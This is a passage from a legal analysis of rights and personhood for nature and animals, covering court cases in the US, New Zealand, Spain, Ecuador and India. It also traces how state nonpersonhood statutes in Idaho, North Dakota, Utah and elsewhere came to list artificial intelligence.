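A case can also end because its lawyer cannot afford to continue. In September 2017 the Denver attorney Jason Flores-Williams sued the State of Colorado in federal court in the name of the Colorado River ecosystem. Members of Deep Green Resistance, a radical environmental group, acted on the river's behalf. No city or state law gave the river rights, so Flores-Williams asked a federal judge to recognise them directly.

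The state asked the judge to dismiss the case, and its attorney general's office warned Flores-Williams that it would seek sanctions if he did not withdraw the suit. A federal judge may penalise a lawyer for a claim that has no basis in existing law, but the rule protects reasonable arguments for changing the law. It is unclear whether this suit qualified for that protection. Flores-Williams withdrew it in December 2017, so the judge never ruled on that question or on whether a river can hold rights.

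A case from Grant Township, a small rural community in western Pennsylvania, led to an actual penalty, not just the threat of one. In 2014 the township adopted an ordinance, drafted with help from CELDF, that gave ecosystems rights and banned companies from disposing of oil and gas waste underground. Pennsylvania General Energy, which planned a disposal well there, sued in federal court. Judge Susan Paradise Baxter refused to let the local watershed join the case as a party, and in 2015 she struck down the main parts of the ordinance, largely because the township had exceeded the powers the state had given it.

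In January 2018 Baxter ordered two of the township's lawyers, Thomas Linzey and Elizabeth Dunne, to pay $52,000 towards the company's legal costs. She found that they had kept making arguments that courts had already rejected in earlier CELDF cases. These arguments mainly concerned the constitutional rights of companies and a community's right to govern itself, so the order did not make claiming rights for a watershed frivolous. It probably still discouraged other lawyers, since CELDF's model ordinances combined watershed rights with these other claims. Anyone bringing a test case also has to expect to lose several times, and Baxter had penalised the lawyers for repeating losing arguments.

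### The elephant cases

Animal advocates have mostly avoided local lawmaking. The Nonhuman Rights Project instead relies on habeas corpus, an old procedure in which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. If courts extended it to elephants, a judge could order a zoo to release one to a sanctuary without new legislation.

In 2018 the group brought such a case for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who lived apart from the only other elephant there. The lower courts dismissed it, and in June 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, affirmed the dismissal five to two. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, described the procedure as a safeguard for the liberty of human beings. According to the lawyers Russell and Mann (2022), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, the majority thought an animal's level of intelligence made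 no difference.

The majority also worried that a ruling for Happy would affect medical research and call into question "the very premises underlying pet ownership", according to the passage quoted in the American Veterinary Medical Association's *New York state appeals court rejects legal personhood for elephant*. The majority welcomed continued public debate about animals but said that people should direct it to the legislature.

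Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson pointed out that opponents of slavery had vigorously used habeas corpus for people whom the law then treated as property. On this view, a court cannot refuse to hear a case because the petitioner lacks legal status when it begins. He thought the court should recognise Happy's right to petition partly because, as E&E News quoted him, "the rights we confer on others define who we are as a society". Rivera called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society". The slavery precedent supports Wilson's view that habeas corpus is flexible, but it is weaker evidence that habeas corpus extends beyond humans, because enslaved people were always human beings whom the law was wronging.

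The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider. The Wildlife Conservation Society opposed the request on behalf of the zoo. In its brief in *The Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, it noted that the Nonhuman Rights Project had announced on the day it lost that it looked forward to citing the dissents in a California elephant case. The New York ruling was still good law in January 2025, when Colorado's justices relied on it.

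The Colorado case concerned five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Seven biologists gave evidence that elephants are self-aware, understand death, and use more than three hundred gestures and signals. There was also evidence that captivity often damages elephants' brains. The zoo disputed the criticism of its care. The trial judge accepted the group's factual claims for the sake of argument, including that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but still dismissed the case.

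The trial judge gave three reasons. Colorado's habeas corpus statute covers "any person", which does not include an elephant. The zoo was complying with the laws that let zoos display animals, so the confinement was lawful. And the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. An outside group that claimed to speak for an AI system against the company running it would probably face the same objection.

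In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court affirmed the decision, but only for the first reason. Justice Berkenkotter (2025) wrote for all six justices who took part, and the court later refused a rehearing. The habeas statute does not define "person". A general definition elsewhere in Colorado law lists individuals, corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity", but the justices read the habeas statute as limited to human beings. They thought that including animals would be such a "monumental change" that legislators would have said so explicitly. They added that the older judge-made law of habeas corpus would not have helped the elephants either, since no American court had extended it to an animal.

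The justices took this approach from *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, a 2004 federal appeals decision on a suit brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The judges in that case accepted that Congress could let animals sue but expected it to say so plainly. The Colorado opinion also makes the biologists' evidence irrelevant, because an elephant is not a person under the statute "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" it may be. A lawyer who sought habeas corpus for an AI system by proving that it was intelligent or conscious would get the same answer in Colorado.

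### How deference can become a dead end

In theory, all of these elephant rulings leave legislatures free to extend habeas corpus to elephants. Connecticut's Appellate Court made a similar point in 2019 about three elephants in a travelling zoo. Oregon's appellate court did too in 2022, when it rejected a neglected horse's suit against its former owner but stressed that state law might still recognise an animal as a person. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*, the Colorado justices agreed with the trial judge that animal rights are "best advanced through the legislative, not judicial, branch".

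An advocate who takes this advice may find that the legislature has already acted. Idaho's and Utah's nonpersonhood statutes bind courts as well as agencies and lawmakers. Courts leave the question to legislators, who respond by forbidding courts to decide it. The judge in the next case then applies a statute, as the Titusville judges did, instead of deferring on an open question. Local voters can't easily change this, because a state statute may preempt what they pass, and in Washington they may lack the power to pass it at all.

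Courts have referred these claims to legislatures, and some states have banned them, but claimants still have some options. Idaho's legislators held hearings on their ban in February and March 2022, before New York's judges had ruled on Happy, so they were not responding to that decision. The legislatures of New York and Colorado can still act on their courts' invitation to legislate. Where a ban exists, later legislators can repeal it, and an amendment to the state constitution would override it. But all of these routes require a statewide majority, and the rivers and animals concerned cannot vote.

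Liebman uses the Idaho and Utah statutes to argue that judges should defer less readily to legislatures. Courts send these questions to legislators because legislators are supposed to deliberate. In his account, the hearings in both states relied on doubtful anecdotes, misdescribed what the animal and nature movements want, and showed little grasp of the legal issues. He concedes that leaving the question to legislators is a credible position "in the abstract", but he advises judges to decide claims under the judge-made common law as they would any other common-law claim.

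This criticism applies best to New York, where the majority was interpreting a common-law procedure that judges had expanded before. It applies less well to Colorado, where the justices were mainly interpreting a statute, and hardly at all to Florida, where the legislature had addressed the question clearly. It also rests on evidence from two legislatures, which Liebman acknowledges may not be representative. Poor hearings in Boise and Salt Lake City are weak evidence of how legislators in Albany would handle the question.

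The best answer to Liebman concerns consequences more than the quality of debate. A judge deciding Happy's case can grant or refuse her petition, but only legislators can write the rules for pets, guide dogs and laboratory mice that a general change in status would require. They could let elephants leave zoos while exempting farms, set a date for the change, and amend the law if it worked badly. They can also overrule a common-law decision, so a court that recognised animals as persons might simply bring about a nonpersonhood statute sooner. James Boyle, a legal scholar whom Liebman quotes, sees some reason to think legislatures are better at complex decisions when technology and public morality are changing quickly, but he adds that people who say so tend to have little practical experience of legislatures.

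This answer seems stronger against full personhood than against a narrow claim. A court could treat access to habeas corpus as a single incident of personhood, as Kurki's bundle theory would allow. It could then order one elephant's transfer on facts like those in Colorado without deciding anything about pet ownership. The New York majority doubted that a ruling could be kept that narrow. Legislatures can set such limits more easily, but those in Idaho and Utah chose general bans instead.

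## Where has legal status for nature survived?

Legal status for nature has lasted in New Zealand, Ecuador, Spain and several US tribal nations, which have recognised natural features as legal persons or holders of rights. The main failure abroad was in India, where a ruling on two rivers was in effect for less than four months. The American defeats alone therefore don't show that such status is bound to fail, and most of them involved towns, or campaigners with no statute behind them.

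### New Zealand's river and mountain

In New Zealand, legal personhood came out of negotiations between the state (the Crown) and Māori tribes (iwi). Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* described the Whanganui iwi's grievances over the Crown taking control of their river, removing minerals from it and diverting its headwaters for hydroelectric power. The two sides signed a deed in 2014, and Parliament gave effect to it in March 2017.

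New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the Whanganui River a legal person, with all the rights, duties and liabilities of one. Two people act in the river's name, jointly holding an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. The first two were Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*.

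The river now owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and its guardians cannot sell them. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain statutes must "recognise and provide for" its status and explain in writing how they did so. The Crown also put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river, which the guardians distribute through competitive grants.

The river's legal status gives its guardians limited control. A company that wants to take water from a tributary needs a permit from the regional council, but not the guardians' consent. The council must take the river's status into account and may decide that the guardians are an affected party, but it can still approve the application. The guardians have more control over the parts of the riverbed that the river owns, because a company may need their consent to use them. The Act also preserves existing permits,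 private property and public access, and it gives Genesis Energy, an electricity company, a seat on the group that writes the river's strategy.

Farmers, councils and power companies therefore kept nearly everything they had, which probably gave them little reason to fight the Act. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Māori writers. Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the state has kept the power to decide, and that the river can act only through state-approved human representatives. The water rules support this criticism. But the Act gives iwi a say in choosing both guardians, and it took the riverbed out of Crown ownership.

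Rivers in New Zealand can be protected without legal personhood. In June 2026, iwi won an Environment Court case that strengthened protection for the Waikato and Waipā rivers, as Husband (2026) reported in *River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection*. Neither river is a legal person, and the iwi relied on Te Ture Whaimana, a strategy that has legal force in local planning.

Legal status for the mountain Taranaki took longer. The Crown confiscated the mountain in 1865 along with 1.2 million acres of surrounding land. In the early 1970s the government backed some Māori proposals for the mountain, then dropped them because of public opposition. A 1978 law gave the mountain to a Māori trust board and immediately returned it to the Crown as a "free gift" to the nation. In January 2025 MPs unanimously commended the bill that made the mountain and its companion peaks a legal person, according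 to 1News' *Te Kāhui Tupua* (2025).

Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*, a body of eight guardians speaks for the mountain. A trust representing eight iwi appoints four of them, and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. The mountain owns the land of the national park around it. According to *Te Ruruku Pūtakerongo* (2023), the New Zealand Government's summary of the settlement, the iwi trust received a one-off NZ$35 million, while the Department of Conservation kept control of the park's budget and daily operations. The guardians and the minister jointly decide on leases in the park. The mountain's status has no direct effect on private land.

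Both Acts are still in force. Parliament made a minor change to the Whanganui Act in July 2026 but did not change the river's status. According to *EIGHT IWI, ONE KAUPAPA* (Tukaki, 2026), the trust behind the Taranaki settlement was looking beyond the mountain in September 2026, towards a larger role in Māori leadership across the region. The settlement may therefore be strengthening the group most likely to defend it.

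### Spain's lagoon

The Mar Menor, on Spain's south-eastern coast, is the largest saltwater lagoon in Europe. After decades of pollution, a citizens' petition led the national parliament to pass Law 19/2022, which made the lagoon and its drainage basin a legal person. The law was the first in Europe to recognise rights for a natural entity (Rigobello and Dueñas Castrillo, 2025, *MAR MENOR LAGOON AS A SUBJECT OF RIGHTS*).

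The Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court's ruling on the law, reprints it in full. The lagoon has a right to exist as an ecosystem and to evolve naturally, which is very close to the wording that failed in Toledo. It also has rights to protection, conservation and restoration. Three bodies look after it:

- a committee of thirteen, with three members from the national government, three from the region and seven from the public
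- a commission of guardians that includes local councils, farmers, fishers, businesses and environmental groups
- a committee of unpaid scientists

Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name and can recover the costs if they win, but the law does not give the lagoon a budget.

Fifty-two MPs from Vox, a radical-right party, asked the court to strike the law down. They argued that a national environmental law had to apply to the whole country, and that regulating one lagoon intruded on the region's powers. The judges answered that national laws already create individual national parks and protect species found only in the Canary Islands. Vox also argued that giving a lagoon rights put it on the same level as human beings, who alone have dignity. The majority replied that legal personality differs from human personality, and that protecting the places people depend on strengthens human dignity.

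Vox's remaining objections resembled those of the Ohio farm. It complained that the lagoon's rights were vague, that a clause repealing all contrary rules left people unsure which rules still applied, and that the law punished conduct it did not define. The judges held that the law created no offences or penalties. Whether an act infringes the lagoon's rights depends on the rest of Spanish law. A farmer whose fertiliser reaches the Mar Menor therefore faces only penalties that other statutes define, whereas the Toledo amendment set its own fines but contained no definitions. The comparison supports the view that fines were the more serious part of Toledo's vagueness problem. But the two countries' constitutional doctrines differ, and the Spanish judges also said that poor drafting is generally not their concern.

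In making this defence, the government's own lawyer played down parts of the law, describing the article on penalties as "merely programmatic" and the article invalidating harmful official acts as a "rhetorical reminder". If that is right, much of the law adds little to existing Spanish law. Its main innovation is that anyone can go to court on the lagoon's behalf.

The vote was seven to five. The dissenting judges thought Spain's constitution gives rights only to persons and protects nature for the sake of people. They pointed out that Spain's 2023 animal welfare law treats animals as sentient beings without making them legal persons. They also objected that the lagoon seemed to have rights but no duties, and that its legal nature was unclear. The majority did not settle whether the lagoon is a public or a private body.

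Implementation has been slow. The commission of guardians was due within three months, but the government did not issue detailed rules for the governing bodies until February 2025, more than two years after the law passed. In the note *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor*, administrative law professor Lozano Cutanda (2025) concludes that legal uncertainty persists even after the ruling and the new rules. Plaza Martín (2025) similarly finds in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* that the law has created new problems and that the court examined only some of them.

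### Ecuador, the tribal nations and India

Ecuador has the clearest example of a court using rights of nature to stop a project. In 2017 the government granted Enami, the state mining company, which had a Canadian partner, mining concessions covering about two-thirds of Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest in the north-west of the country. The local municipality, Cotacachi, went to court, and in November 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled for the forest. Nobody could yet prove that exploration would wipe out a species, but the judges relied on Article 73 of the constitution, which requires the state to take precautions where an activity could lead to extinction. They cancelled the project's environmental registration and water permits and barred mining in the reserve.

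Ecuador's constitution lets any person, community or people ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights, but it does not name a guardian or provide a budget. The ruling in the Los Cedros case mainly restrained the state, which had issued the permits, and did not fine a private business for breaking an undefined rule. It did not end large-scale mining elsewhere in Ecuador. The rights depend on the constitution, and in November 2025 voters rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for an assembly to write a new one.

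High Country News reported that US tribal nations, including the Yurok Tribe and the White Earth Nation, have used their sovereignty to enact rights of nature. The Yurok recognised the Klamath River as a legal person in 2019. White Earth, in Minnesota, gave wild rice legal rights in 2018, and its government and courts enforce them. State legislatures generally cannot override a tribe's laws on its reservation.

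White Earth tested its law in 2021, after Minnesota's natural resources department let the company building the Line 3 oil pipeline pump billions of gallons of groundwater. The tribe sued the department in tribal court in the name of wild rice. The pipeline opened that October. In March 2022 the tribe's own appeals court dismissed the case because the department's actions took place off the reservation and its officials were not members of the tribe. The law survived, but the tribe could not use it to stop the pumping.

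In India, judges acted without legislation. On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, the Himalayan state where the Ganges and the Yamuna rise, declared both rivers legal persons. Indian law has long treated Hindu idols as persons that can own property, which gave the court a precedent of sorts. The judges named three officials to act as the rivers' parents, including the state's chief secretary and its senior lawyer. The state government objected that the rivers flow through several other states, where it has no authority, and that it was unclear who would pay if flood victims sued a river. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017.

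### Four features, with exceptions

The surviving cases tend to share four features: a national or otherwise sovereign body granted the status, a specific representative speaks for the entity, the entity's powers are limited, and a group with its own claim supports it.

| Case | Granted by | Who speaks for it | Limits on its powers | Group with its own claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River | National parliament | Two guardians | Yes, especially over water | Iwi with Treaty claims | In force |
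| Taranaki | National parliament | Eight guardians | Yes, no direct effect on private land | Iwi with Treaty claims | In force |
| Mar Menor | National parliament | Three bodies, and anyone in court | No new penalties | Regional petitioners | Upheld 2024 |
| Los Cedros | National constitution | Anyone | Few | Municipality | Mining stopped 2021 |
| White Earth wild rice | Tribal nation | The tribe | Reservation only | The tribe | In force, lost its test case |
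| Ganges and Yamuna | State-level court | Three officials | Few | None in particular | Suspended 2017 |
| Lake Erie | City voters | Any resident | Few | Residents after a water crisis | Struck down 2020 |

Seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, especially since the New Zealand settlements have all four, but the exceptions are more informative.

Whether legal status for nature survives seems to depend most on whether a sovereign body enacted it. Toledo, Everett and the Florida cities all lost at least partly because a higher level of government had authority over the subject, and the Indian ruling ran into a similar problem. But some local laws last. The Spanish judges listed examples from Santa Monica in California, a county in Quebec and three Brazilian cities. Perhaps nobody with enough at stake has challenged them. A law that burdens nobody can survive almost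 anywhere, so survival alone is a poor measure of success. A US state legislature could grant rights to a river statewide, subject to federal law, but Ohio, Florida, Idaho and Utah have used the same power to block such rights.

A named guardian seems the least important of the four. Ecuador has none and produced the strongest ruling. The Ganges and the Yamuna had three, two of whom worked for the state government that asked the Supreme Court to intervene. A guardian can still settle who is entitled to speak for an entity that can't choose its own representative, a question that troubled the trial judge in Colorado's elephant case.

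Limiting a law's power helps it avoid opposition, but limits are not always necessary or sufficient. In the Los Cedros case, a broad right survived and stopped a mine because it was in the constitution, which overrides ordinary statutes and permits. A city charter lacks that rank, and Everett's campaigners lost even though they confined their law to the city. The limits that protected the Whanganui and Mar Menor laws also explain much of their weakness, since the river's guardians cannot veto a water permit and the lagoon's law creates no penalties.

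The New Zealand cases differ from the others because the iwi had bargaining power over the government that makes the law. They had historical claims that the Crown wanted to settle, and personhood was part of the settlement. Local support was not enough in Toledo, where residents had a grievance of their own and voted for the amendment but had nothing that Ohio needed from them. Everett's campaign also had no equivalent to the iwi's claims. The Tulalip Tribes, whose reservation lies just north of the city, did not endorse its initiative, although their chairwoman welcomed the result. White Earth had a strong claim and its own government, but neither gave it authority over a state agency outside the reservation. AI systems could not easily gain legal status as nature did in New Zealand, because no group has a comparable historical claim to settle on their behalf.

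## How did state laws against river rights come to cover AI?

Ohio and Florida passed the first state laws against rights of nature, and neither law covers AI. AI first appeared in an Idaho bill in February 2022, and legislators in North Dakota, Utah and Washington then included it in their own bills. The most likely explanation is that the subject changed with the Idaho bill, from nature, which has no obvious connection with software, to who can be a person. Legislators drafting a bill about personhood have reason to list every candidate they know of.

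### Laws about nature alone

Ohio's 2019 budget clause is a standing bar, a statute that stops nature, or anyone suing for it, from bringing a case. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Standing of nature or ecosystem*, people also can't join a case on nature's behalf in the courts of common pleas, the state's main trial courts. The clause forbids suits there against people acting for nature, which gives a river's advocates some protection. State agencies can still enforce pollution and wildlife laws.

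The clause defines nature as plants, animals, the landscape and, generally, areas that are not "human or human creations". An AI system is a human creation, so the clause does not apply to it. The clause also does not mention personhood. It removes the means of enforcing a lake's rights but leaves open whether a lake could have any.

In 2020 Florida used preemption, passing a statute that bars local governments from granting legal rights to animals, plants, waterways or any other natural feature through ordinances, county charters or any other local rule. As Titusville's campaigners discovered, it also stops local governments from giving people new rights to a clean environment. Liebman does not count it as a nonpersonhood statute, because it reserves the decision to the state without saying who can be a person. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives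 Staff Analysis* (2020), written about a companion bill, state law or the state constitution could still grant such rights, and residents could still sue over breaches of existing environmental rules.

The staff analysis also shows what prompted the bill, and all of its examples concern nature. It covers the rivers that gained rights in New Zealand, India and Colombia, and the failed suit for the Colorado River, which it calls lengthy although the lawyer withdrew it within three months. It describes two local measures, in New Mexico and Colorado, that the energy industry had defeated in court. In Florida, an Orange County commission had just approved a committee to consider rights for the Wekiva and Econlockhatchee rivers.

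Neither state's full legislature voted on the question by itself. Florida's ban became law as part of a larger water bill, the Clean Waterways Act. Both houses passed that bill unanimously, but the vote is poor evidence of how legislators felt about river rights. The stand-alone companion bill had cleared its first subcommittee 14–1. The Florida Senate's *SB 1854* (2022) would have repealed the ban, but the state's courts were still applying it in 2024.

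### Idaho adds AI

Representative Tammy Nichols, a Republican, introduced a bill in Idaho in February 2022 that dealt only with personhood. The only operative sentence of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects" regardless of any other law. The bill is the earliest text in this series to mention AI.

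There is little sign that AI mattered much to the drafters. Deseret News reported at the time that Nichols worried that nonhuman entities would gain personhood as a way to limit access to natural resources. The bill does not define artificial intelligence, and it is unclear who suggested including it. AI Frontiers concludes that the bill covered AI only incidentally, which seems right. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, not in late 2022 as AI Frontiers states.

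The first version of the bill had two serious flaws. It denied personhood to animals without exception, and human beings are animals. It also denied personhood to inanimate objects, which arguably include companies, and it would have overridden any other Idaho law, including the laws that make companies legal persons. No judge would have ruled that people in Idaho had lost their personhood, but someone facing a company in court might have argued that the company could no longer sue. The House State Affairs Committee still sent the bill to the floor on 23 February and recommended that it pass.

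Nichols came back on 1 March with a substitute, House Bill 720, which put "nonhuman" before "animals" and added a saving clause. Under the clause, the ban does not revoke the legal personhood of any municipality, corporation, or other legal or business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022 (enacted text reprinted in Blomquist, Long and Gladd, *Idaho Legislation*). The House passed the substitute 50–17 and the Senate 30–5.

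The saving clause exempts companies without explaining why a company can be a person and a river cannot. Its cut-off date is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, the clause protects only entities that existed by July 2022, so a company founded in 2023 would have to argue that it is not an inanimate object. On the more natural reading, it protects the kinds of entity that Idaho already recognised, which would include new corporations but not a new legal form designed for AI agents.

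An ordinary company run by AI systems is harder to classify. According to Liebman, the legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of such "autonomous corporations". AI Frontiers points out that the state bans do not address whether a company's managers must be persons. An AI system might therefore get many of the practical benefits of personhood, such as control over property and contracts, by running a company that is already a legal person.

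Idaho's statute does not define personhood or say which public bodies it binds, although Liebman reads it as covering courts, agencies and lawmakers. It forbids only the granting of personhood, so if another state made an AI system a legal person, someone could argue that an Idaho judge could recognise that status without violating the statute.

### Did North Dakota ban AI personhood?

North Dakota's bill came next, in January 2023, and clearly drew on Idaho's. The original text of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* lists Idaho's four categories in the same order, then adds corporations and governmental entities. It declares an individual's rights superior to those of all six and denies them personhood "or any right personhood entails". Its saving clause is almost word for word Idaho's. NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*, a campaign page supporting the bill, warned that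 campaigners wanted rivers and other nonhuman entities to become persons in order to restrict the use of natural resources. Its wording closely matches reports of what Nichols had said in Idaho.

North Dakota's drafters carelessly copied Idaho's solution for companies. They left out the word "nonhuman", so the bill again denied personhood to all animals, including humans. They also added corporations to the list of things denied personhood but exempted existing ones. Read literally, the bill would have stopped anyone from creating a new corporation.

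The North Dakota House Human Services Committee's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), filed with the Senate's records and the written testimony, show how the bill's text changed. The House committee heard the bill for ten minutes and endorsed it 12–1 the next day. In the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, offered to take corporations and governmental entities off the list. A senator proposed that amendment on the morning of 8 March and then withdrew it. That afternoon the committee voted 6–0 for a different amendment, which replaced the whole ban with an edit to an existing definition.

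As enacted, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines a person as an individual, organization, government, political subdivision or government agency, and excludes environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. The Senate passed it 47–0, the House agreed 85–5, and the governor signed it in April 2023.

Sources disagree about what this law does. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described it as a ban on legal personhood for AI. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, a 2026 news report, groups it with the Idaho and Utah laws, and AI Frontiers counts the state among four that have banned AI personhood. Liebman says the law only supplies a general definition for interpreting statutes.

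Liebman is right. The definition appears in a list of terms for use throughout the state's code, which Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces. The list begins "unless the context otherwise requires or unless otherwise defined", so the definition is a default. Judges and officials use it to interpret the word "person" in North Dakota statutes, but it does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. The legislature could pass a law on AI agents next year and define "person" differently for that law without contradicting it. The definition also applies only to words in the code, so it does not directly govern claims under judge-made law.

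The confusion is understandable, because the House first passed a real ban under the same bill number. The law's definition also has some effect. If a North Dakota statute lets "any person" file a complaint or claim compensation, an AI system presumably cannot use it. In Colorado's elephant case, the justices had to decide whether "person" in a statute included an elephant, and a definition like North Dakota's would have given them a starting answer. But North Dakota does not have a nonpersonhood statute. When Utah's legislature met in 2024, only Idaho had one.

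### Utah's eleven categories

Representative Walt Brooks, a Republican, introduced Utah's House Bill 249 in January 2024. The House passed it 58–11 and the Senate 19–6, and it took effect on 1 May. The Utah Code now forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories:

- artificial intelligence
- inanimate objects
- bodies of water
- land
- real property, meaning buildings and other permanent structures
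- atmospheric gases
- astronomical objects
- weather
- plants
- nonhuman animals
- any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being

The last category refers to biologists' broadest groupings of living things, so it covers bacteria and fungi. AI comes first on the list, but the chapter does not define it, although it defines land, bodies of water and real property. Most of the categories concern the natural world, and the drafters concentrated their effort there too. In *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* (Debele, 2024), the Earth Law Center, which advocates rights for ecosystems, similarly said that a movement for the personhood of nature already existed, whereas blocking personhood for AI was "purely speculative".

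Utah defined personhood much more precisely than Idaho did. In its statute, the term means the legal rights and obligations of either an individual or a person other than an individual, such as a company. The second meaning matters for AI because the practical case for AI personhood usually involves something like a company's status. Someone who opposes human-like rights for machines might still accept a machine that can own assets and pay damages, but Utah's definition rules out both kinds of status.

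Utah's statute seems unlikely to remove the personhood of corporations, because its definition assumes that some persons are not individuals, and another part of the state's code treats corporations as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against the statute, argued that corporate personhood was in doubt because Utah has no saving clause like Idaho's. The statute's list does not mention corporations, as Davis, a lawyer for the group, noted, so they could come under it only as inanimate objects.

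The statute is less clear about whether it forbids single rights or only full legal personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that any entity with a legal right is a legal person, so no nonhuman on the list may have any right. It gave Utah's pet trusts as an example. If a pet has a right to the money in its trust, the pet is a legal person, and the new statute would prevent courts from enforcing the trust.

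The argument depends on the orthodox view of personhood and fails under Kurki's bundle theory. The ban's text probably fits the narrow reading better, since "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" seems to mean a whole set of rights and obligations, not any single one. At the Senate committee hearing, Senator Michael Kennedy also suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without making it a person. If that is correct, the ban would not stop Utah from passing a welfare law for AI systems. No court has ruled on the point.

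### A legislature that binds itself

Utah's statute explicitly binds the courts, the state legislature, the legislative bodies of cities and counties, and any other public body that makes rules or decides disputes. It forbids them to recognise personhood as well as to grant it, which closes the gap in Idaho's wording. Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer, had warned of this gap in written testimony in North Dakota, saying that an AI system with personhood in a neighbouring state would bring its rights across the border.

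The ban matters most for courts and local councils. A Utah judge may no longer recognise an elephant or an AI system as a person under the common law, and a county cannot grant personhood to a lake. The clause that binds the legislature has much less force, because one legislature generally cannot prevent the next from changing the law. If a later legislature granted personhood to an AI system, the new statute would almost certainly prevail.

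The Nonhuman Rights Project and Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City attorney, sued in January 2025, relying on four clauses of Utah's constitution. They argued mainly that the legislature had taken over the courts' job by dictating the answer to a common-law question in every future case. They also argued that the statute permanently fixed that answer, and mentioned artificial general intelligence as one development that might lead a later generation to want a different one.

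Neither argument is strong. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the legislature may "create, define, and modernize the law", and legislatures often replace common-law rules with statutes. As for future legislatures, the plaintiffs cited a Utah judge's warning that a legislature that could pass unrepealable laws would be altering the constitution. But if a legislature lacks that power, a later one can repeal the statute.

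The court did not rule on these questions. To show that they could sue, the plaintiffs relied on a Utah rule that lets a suitable party raise issues of great public importance without an injury of its own. They pointed out that Brooks had cited their case on behalf of Happy the elephant as a reason for his bill. The State of Utah (2025) replied that they lacked standing and that the dispute was a political question, which courts leave to the other branches of government. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 as unsuitable for a court to decide. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes the case as pending, which is correct only if there has been an appeal.

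### Copies in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri

In February 2025, three months after Everett's voters approved rights for the Snohomish River's watershed, two Washington legislators introduced *House Bill 2029*. It lists the same eleven categories as Utah's law, in the same order, from artificial intelligence to the "taxonomic domain". It also uses Utah's definitions of land, bodies of water and real property, and like Utah's law, it does not define AI. The drafters changed "human being" to "natural person" and adapted the list of public bodies to Washington's code.

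The Regulatory Review reports that bills in South Carolina and Missouri use the same list and definitions as Utah. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721*, an official summary of the Missouri bill, gives the same eleven categories in the same order, though it has a taxonomic "species" where Utah has "domain". The three legislatures are unlikely to have independently listed atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather in that order, so AI seems to have entered their legislation as part of a ready-made list.

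The fact that a state copied a bill's text does not show how much anyone there cared about each item in it. A river prompted the Washington bill, which would have covered AI even if nobody there had thought about AI. The Regulatory Review similarly criticizes legislators in most of these states for not debating AI consciousness on its own terms. Missouri is a partial exception, because legislators there have also proposed a separate bill about AI alone.

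HB 2029 had not become law by September 2026, and it might not have stopped Everett's measure even if it had, because it is unclear whether the watershed's new rights amounted to legal personhood. That depends on the same question that Utah's courts have not answered. Florida's ban on "any legal rights" for nature would clearly have covered the watershed's rights. The personhood bills cover many more kinds of entity than Florida's law does, but they may do less to stop the river ordinances that inspired them.

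### The six measures compared

| Measure | Entities listed | Public bodies bound | What it forbids | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2019 | Nature and ecosystems | Courts of common pleas | Suits by nature or on its behalf, and suits against its representatives | State enforcement, and people's suits over their own losses |
| Florida, 2020 | Plants, animals, bodies of water, the rest of the natural environment | Local governments | Legal rights for nature, and new environmental rights for people | Rights under state law or the state constitution |
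| Idaho, 2022 | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | None named, but apparently all | Granting personhood | Existing kinds of company, and perhaps single rights |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Environmental elements, AI, animals, inanimate objects | Anyone applying the state's code | Nothing outright, but it excludes them from the usual meaning of "person" | A different definition in any other statute |
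| Utah, 2024 | AI and ten other categories | Courts, the legislature, local councils, bodies that make rules or decide disputes | Granting or recognising legal personhood | Companies, and perhaps single rights |
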